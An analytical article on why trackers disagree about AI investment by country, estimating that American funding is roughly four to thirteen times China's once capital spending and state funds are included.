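Data companies track the money that young companies raise from investors, which helps pay for chips, researchers and electricity. By their counts, American companies received 75 to 85 per cent of the world's investment in private AI companies in 2025, and Chinese companies about 5 per cent or less. But these counts leave out much of the money behind frontier AI. Google and Alibaba can spend their own revenue, and the Chinese government has its own investment funds.

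### Why the trackers disagree

The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* uses deal records from the data company Preqin to count venture capital, which is equity investment in young private companies. Stanford HAI's AI Index uses records from another data company, Quid, to count "private investment", a broader category.

| Received by companies in 2025 | OECD | AI Index |
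|---|---|---|
| World | $258.7bn | $344.7bn |
| United States | $194bn (75%) | $285.9bn (83%) |
| China | $13.9bn (5%) | $12.4bn (4%) |
| United Kingdom | $13.8bn (5%) | $5.9bn (2%) |
| European Union | $15.8bn (6%) | – |
| Two-country share | 80% | 87% |

The AI Index's figure for the United States alone is $27 billion higher than the OECD's figure for the whole world. The difference between their worldwide totals comes entirely from American companies, since the OECD counts slightly more money than the AI Index outside the United States ($65 billion against $59 billion). A broader definition should raise every country's total, so it does not easily explain this gap.

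One likely cause is the types of deal each source counts. The OECD leaves out mergers, add-on acquisitions and purchases of existing shares because that money goes to other investors and not to the start-up, according to its methodological note, *Preqin data*. Quid's definition of a private placement includes newly issued "equity or debt", and Stanford HAI also includes private equity. If a data-centre company borrows $5 billion from private lenders to buy chips, the loan could count in the AI Index but not in the OECD's data. Many of the largest borrowers of this kind are American. Colorado received $19 billion in the AI Index's figures, more than any other state except California. The data-centre operator Vantage has its headquarters in Colorado, but no leading model developer does.

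Deal sizes fit this explanation. The average deal is worth $66.5 million in the AI Index and $35.8 million in the OECD's data. Dividing the totals by these averages gives about 5,200 deals for the AI Index and 7,200 for the OECD, so the AI Index total is higher even though it includes fewer deals.

The trackers differ in what they count as an AI company. According to Stanford HAI, Quid searches company descriptions and websites for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning", and keeps companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The OECD combines Preqin's own categories with a longer list of keywords, including "computer vision", "predictive analytics" and "autonomous vehicles". With either method, a company that adds AI to its description can have its whole funding round counted as AI investment.

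The choice of keywords may have mattered more for China in earlier years. The OECD and the AI Index nearly agree on China for 2025, but the OECD's long-run total is more than twice as high. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) gives the OECD's totals for 2012 to 2024 as $598 billion for the United States and $276 billion for China, a ratio of 2.2 to one. The AI Index's figures for 2013 to 2024 are $471 billion and $119 billion, or 3.9 to one. Between 2012 and 2022, investors put $147 billion into AI companies in mobility and autonomous vehicles, and 94 per cent of it went to the United States and China.

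How a tracker dates a deal can also affect its figures. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round in March 2025, but its investors paid in instalments until December. A tracker could record the whole amount in March, each instalment as it arrived, or the whole amount on completion. Neither the OECD nor Stanford HAI explains which rule it uses. If a round spans two calendar years, the American share could rise in either year depending on the rule.

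The OECD's figures changed a lot within weeks. The Asia Business Daily's *72% of AI Venture Capital Goes to the U.S* (2025) reports that OECD data showed $158.4 billion worldwide for the first nine months of 2025. The full-year total is $100 billion higher. For comparison, the data company Crunchbase counted about $45 billion for AI companies in the third quarter, according to The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025). Either the OECD counted much of OpenAI's round in the last quarter, or Preqin added many older deals late. The OECD warns that late additions are common, especially for small deals.

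Other trackers confirm the American lead. The data company CB Insights put the American share of AI funding at 85 per cent for roughly the first nine months of 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *What's new in venture capital?* (2025). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) publishes a series that combines venture capital, private equity and acquisitions. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) adjusts every country's figure in this series for American inflation, so the amounts change but the shares do not. Its world total includes only the countries that CSET covers, so shares calculated from it are slightly too high.

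### Where the investors are

All these shares are based on where the companies receiving the money are located. Stanford HAI obscures this when it describes the United States as "committing 23 times more than China", because some of the money that American companies receive comes from abroad.

The OECD also counts by investor. American investors supplied $124 billion of AI venture capital in 2025, which the OECD gives as 56 per cent of the world total. But $124 billion is only 48 per cent of $258.7 billion. The OECD could not identify an investor's country for about $36 billion and left that money out:

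258.7 − 36 = 222.7
124 / 222.7 = 0.56

American investors supplied between 48 and 62 per cent of the money, depending on how much of the unidentified money was American. American companies received 75 per cent, or $194 billion. Since American investors supplied at most $160 billion worldwide, at least $34 billion of what American companies received must have come from foreign investors.

| Share of AI venture capital, 2025 | By company | By investor |
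|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 56% |
| United Kingdom | 5% | 9% |
| China | 5% | 8% |
| European Union | 6% | 7% |
| Two-country share | 80% | 63% |

AI funding looks much less concentrated when counted by the investor's country instead of the company's. The HHI is at least 0.57 by company, which corresponds to at most 1.8 equal-sized countries, and at least 0.32 by investor, which corresponds to at most 3.1.

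Part of this difference comes from how the OECD divides deals. When investors from several countries take part, it credits each country with an equal share of the money. If American funds put $12 billion into a round and a Singaporean fund put in $1 billion, the OECD would credit each country with $6.5 billion. The largest rounds attract investors from many countries, so if Americans usually supply most of the money, this method understates their share.

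An investor's registered location can also be misleading. Investors from the Cayman Islands supplied about 2 per cent of the total, and the OECD suggests that tax rules are one reason. A fund in California may be investing the savings of Canadian teachers or the oil revenue of a Gulf state, but none of these trackers traces the money back to its original owners.

Counting venture capital by company better shows who can afford large training runs, while counting it by investor shows who might profit from or influence those companies.

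### The shares since 2022

The AI Index reports yearly figures for the same category of investment. The table's figures for 2022 and 2023 come from the 2023 and 2024 editions, and the 2024 figures are calculated from the growth rates in the 2026 edition.

| Year | World | United States | China | Two-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $91.9bn | $47.4bn (52%) | $13.4bn (15%) | 66% |
| 2023 | $96.0bn | $67.2bn (70%) | $7.8bn (8%) | 78% |
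| 2024 | $151.5bn | $109.9bn (73%) | $9.4bn (6%) | 79% |
| 2025 | $344.7bn | $285.9bn (83%) | $12.4bn (4%) | 87% |

Venture capital funding for American companies grew sixfold from 2022 to 2025, while funding for Chinese companies fell slightly. The HHI rose from about 0.3 to 0.69, so the effective number of countries fell from more than three to 1.4.

Later editions revise the figures for earlier years, as they do for notable models. The 2026 edition puts the world total for 2022 at $113 billion, 23 per cent more than the original figure. The American share for 2022 would be 61 per cent if all the added money went to American companies and 42 per cent if none did. The share has risen too much since then for revisions to explain the increase.

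The 2026 edition also allows a check within a single snapshot. Subtracting 2024 and 2025 from its cumulative totals leaves $362 billion for the United States (55 to 64 per cent of the world total) and $110 billion for China (17 to 20 per cent) between 2013 and 2023. The shares are ranges because Stanford HAI doesn't label the world figures for the first few years. Both countries' shares in 2024 and 2025 are far outside these ranges.

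The OECD's data show a similar jump, with the American share rising from 64 per cent in 2024, as The Asia Business Daily reports, to 75 per cent in 2025.

AI funding is much more concentrated by country than AI companies are. Stanford HAI counted 3,499 AI companies that received their first funding in 2025, of which 56 per cent were American and 5 per cent Chinese. The number of American companies grew by 78 per cent in a year, while the money they raised grew by 160 per cent.

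For 2026, the most detailed figures come from the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, an American industry group. Axios (2026) reports that American companies of all kinds raised $412.7 billion in venture capital in the first half of the year, more than in any previous full year. AI companies received $355.9 billion of this, according to SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026).

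*Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) puts venture funding by the end of September at $515.8 billion in the United States and $698 billion worldwide. The American share was about 74 per cent. AI received 82.7 per cent of the American funding. There are no comparable national figures for AI alone yet, but AI accounts for so much of the total that the American share of AI funding can't be very different.

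The American share of world venture capital seems to have fallen during 2026, from 78 per cent in the first half to 60 per cent in the third quarter. The third-quarter share relies on a world total from the accounting firm KPMG, reported in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026), which may not be comparable with the other figures. KPMG (2026) also notes improving investment in China and a strong quarter in Europe. But one quarter is too short to show a trend, especially when a single deal can be worth more than $100 billion.

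### What a single round can do

OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round in the first half of 2026, according to GamesBeat's *1st half of 2026 breaks VC records* (2026). That was 30 per cent of all the venture capital American companies raised in those six months. Without that round, the American share of global venture capital would have been 72 per cent instead of 78.

The same calculation works for 2025. If a country's companies received A out of a world total of T, removing one of its rounds, worth x, changes its share to:

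(A − x) / (T − x)

Excluding OpenAI's $40 billion round from the OECD's figures lowers the American share from 75 per cent to 70 per cent ((194 − 40) / (258.7 − 40)). The American share rose by almost 11 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, and this one round accounts for more than four of them.

The OECD probably counted all of OpenAI's $40 billion round in 2025. It puts the year's five largest deals at nearly $63 billion. OpenAI's round, $13 billion for Anthropic, $5.3 billion for xAI, $2.3 billion for the coding company Anysphere and $2 billion for Mistral add up to $62.6 billion. Other combinations could give the same total, so the match isn't proof. If these were the five largest deals, leaving them all out would lower the American share to 68 per cent.

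In smaller countries, a few funding rounds can account for most of a year's change in AI venture capital. Three deals worth $6.7 billion made up about half of the United Kingdom's total in 2025. Without them, its share of the world total would have been under 3 per cent instead of 5. Mistral's round is worth almost half of the $4.4 billion that the AI Index records for France. Below first place, country rankings are therefore a poor measure of AI industries as a whole.

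Very large rounds also make up a growing share of venture capital. According to the OECD, deals over $100 million accounted for 73 per cent of AI venture capital in 2025. Axios puts their share of all American venture capital in the first half of 2026 at over 81 per cent. A month later, Dina (2026) gave a higher figure in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*. The median AI deal in 2025 was still only $5 million, so the national shares mostly reflect where a few dozen companies have their headquarters.

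### How much reaches frontier developers

Most AI companies don't build frontier models. AI companies in healthcare and biotechnology received $20 billion of venture capital in 2025, more than the $13 billion Anthropic raised in one round. Other AI companies make legal software, robots or advertising tools, usually with someone else's models.

Adding up the frontier developers' known rounds gives a minimum estimate of their share of the OECD's world total. The 2025 rounds of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, together with $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, total $62.3 billion, or 24 per cent of the world total. American companies received 97 per cent of this money, and Mistral received the remaining $2 billion.

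The OECD's category of "IT infrastructure and hosting" gives a rough maximum of $109.3 billion, or 42 per cent of the total. The category includes Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, but also companies such as Databricks, which sells data-management software. The AI Index's category for models, infrastructure and research also comes to 42 per cent. HumanX's *40% of the funding was attracted by foundation models* (2026), which uses Crunchbase data, gives a similar figure for developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

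Frontier developers received between a quarter and two-fifths of AI venture capital in 2025. They probably received a larger share in 2026, since OpenAI's round alone was a third of the money American AI companies raised in the first half of the year.

The trackers' figures for "generative AI" can't narrow this range. The OECD gives $35.3 billion for 2025, which is less than OpenAI's round alone, so it must have classified at least part of that round as something else. The AI Index gives $170.9 billion, almost five times as much.

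Venture capital is an even poorer guide to frontier development in China. Alibaba and ByteDance develop leading models with their own money. DeepSeek began as a project of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funded its early models, including the one that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025.

### What the trackers leave out

#### American companies' capital spending

The largest omission is what established companies spend on data centres, chips and other equipment. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on these in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is almost 60 per cent more than the OECD's total for AI venture capital worldwide.

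Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists planned capital spending for 2026 of about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total of up to $740 billion would be 80 per cent more than in 2025.

Stanford HAI puts Google's 2025 capital spending at more than $150 billion. That figure is probably a mistake, since Alphabet reported about $91 billion for the year.

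Not all of this spending is for AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and every cloud company needs ordinary servers. Some of the money pays for data centres outside the United States, though the American companies own them.

Adding capital spending to venture capital can also count the same dollar twice. If an AI developer raises $10 billion from investors and pays it to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends it on chips, the $10 billion appears once as venture capital and again as capital spending. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so the overlap could be tens of billions of dollars.

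#### Chinese companies' spending

Chinese technology companies also build data centres with their own money, but no tracker adds up their spending on AI. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are the other large spenders. If these three together spend one to three times as much as Alibaba, the total for all four is about $35 billion to $70 billion a year. That multiple is an assumption, and the total excludes the state-owned telecoms companies.

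#### Chinese government funds

The Chinese government invests through guidance funds, which are supposed to earn a return and support its industrial goals. *Government as Venture Capitalist in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) estimates that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, with about a fifth of that, $184 billion, going to AI companies.

The $184 billion that the guidance funds invested in AI companies is more than the $132 billion of private investment that the AI Index records for China between 2013 and 2025. But it shouldn't be compared with America's $285.9 billion, because it covers 24 years and the American figure covers only one. The funds invested an average of about $8 billion a year, or about $18 billion if they invested all of it in the last ten years.

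Some of this government money may already be in the private investment figures. Stanford HAI warns that Quid's data don't account for government-backed funding in countries like China, but Stanford HAI's appendix lists governments among the investors whose minority stakes Quid records. When a guidance fund and a private investor finance the same company, Quid may well include the whole round.

Guidance funds change the comparison most for earlier years. The United States had 3.3 times as much private investment as China from 2013 to 2023, according to the AI Index. Adding all $184 billion from guidance funds to China's total lowers the ratio to 1.2. American private investment has since grown so fast that guidance funds of the same size would change the ratio much less.

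China announced another state venture fund in March 2025, with a headline value of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies. The government expects to raise this amount over 20 years, partly from local governments and private investors. Even if AI companies received all of it, they would get about $7 billion a year.

The American government spends less through comparable channels. Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion in AI-related contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, or about $1.7 billion a year.

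#### Gulf funds, share listings and Europe

State-backed investors from the Gulf appear in the trackers mainly through other countries' companies. When they buy shares in an American start-up, the money counts as American if it is sorted by the company's country, and as Emirati or Saudi if it is sorted by the investor's. The trackers mostly leave out their spending on data centres. The cloud deal between Amazon and the Saudi company Humain is worth $5 billion, more than twice what the AI Index records for all Saudi AI companies in 2025. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is a partner in Stargate, which plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. The AI Index lists only $4.2 billion for the United Arab Emirates over 13 years.

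The AI Index counts money that companies raise by listing their shares in its broader total for corporate investment, but not in the private investment behind the ratio of 23 to one. Private investment and acquisitions account for $559.1 billion of the $581.7 billion broader total, so share offerings raised at most $22.6 billion worldwide in 2025. CoreWeave's listing, the largest by an American technology company since 2021, raised $1.5 billion.

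Stock market listings could bias future comparisons more than past ones. The Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising roughly $0.6 billion each. Listed companies can keep raising money by selling new shares to the public, and trackers of private investment won't count that money. If Chinese developers list earlier than American ones, China's share of private investment will fall even if its companies raise just as much in total.

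Europe's share may be too low for a different reason, since venture capital can be a small part of AI investment. The OECD cites an experimental estimate, derived from national accounts, that AI-related investment within the EU could have reached €294 billion in 2023, or 2.4 times global AI venture capital that year. The estimate covers spending by ordinary companies and public bodies, little of which has anything to do with frontier models.

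### The ratio with the missing money included

Adding these amounts for 2025 changes the AI Index's 23-to-one ratio a lot. The table uses $35 billion to $70 billion for Chinese companies' capital spending and $8 billion to $18 billion for guidance funds. The guidance fund range assumes that the funds kept investing at their earlier pace.

| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
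| Private investment (AI Index) | $286bn | $12bn | 23 |
| The same plus large companies' capital spending | $696bn | $47bn to $82bn | 8 to 15 |
| The same plus government funding | $698bn | $55bn to $100bn | 7 to 13 |
| The same, with only 60% of American capital spending | $534bn | $55bn to $100bn | 5 to 10 |

The last row allows for American capital spending that is unrelated to AI or already in the venture figures. It makes no such deduction for China, so it probably understates the American lead. Starting from the OECD's venture capital figures, where the ratio is 14 to one, would lower the bottom of the range to about four to one.

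American funding is therefore plausibly four to 13 times China's. The middle of that range fits the distribution of AI chips, since American companies own about nine times as much computing power as there is in China. Gulf money and share listings are too small, or too hard to assign to either country, to change the result much.

Chinese companies' capital spending is the largest source of uncertainty. When China's total is around $80 billion, each extra $10 billion lowers the ratio by about one. The four American companies plan to increase their spending by 80 per cent in 2026, so the ratio would stay the same only if Chinese spending grew as fast.

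### Whether a dollar buys more in China

Some people object to any comparison in dollars because engineers earn less in China, buildings cost less, and industrial electricity is often cheap. A Chinese company could then do the same work as an American one with a smaller budget, and the comparison would exaggerate the American advantage.

Frontier developers spend much of their money on advanced chips, which have an international price. Lower engineering salaries in China don't make an Nvidia chip any cheaper for a Chinese company. The company may even pay more, since Chinese buyers of the H20 paid about three times the H100's price for the same computing power.

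Both arguments are right about part of the budget, and a simple formula combines them. Let w be the share of a Chinese company's budget that goes on chips, q the price of chips in China relative to the United States, and p the relative price of everything else. One dollar spent in China then buys as much as this many dollars in the United States:

w/q + (1 − w)/p

Prices in China are roughly half the American level across the whole economy, so a dollar spent there at local prices buys about two dollars' worth of goods and services. A software start-up that spends 10 per cent of its budget on chips at international prices gets $0.10 worth of chips and $1.80 worth of everything else for each dollar, or $1.90 in total. A frontier developer that spends 60 per cent on chips gets $0.60 and $0.80, or $1.40. If chips cost that developer three times as much as they would in the United States, it gets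 $0.20 and $0.80, or $1.00, and has no cost advantage.

The objection therefore applies mainly to companies that use AI, and much less to those that train the largest models. Even with the 1.4 multiplier, the range only falls from 4–13 to 3–9.

The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 23-to-one investment ratio with the American lead of 2.7 per cent on Arena, and raises the question of whether China has found a way to compete without the money. The comparison is weak evidence about efficiency, because the percentage depends on an arbitrary scale and the ratio includes investment in thousands of companies that don't train frontier models while leaving out the budgets of Alibaba and ByteDance, which do. A fair test would compare what each developer spent on research, training and staff with the performance of its models, but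 few developers in either country publish those figures.
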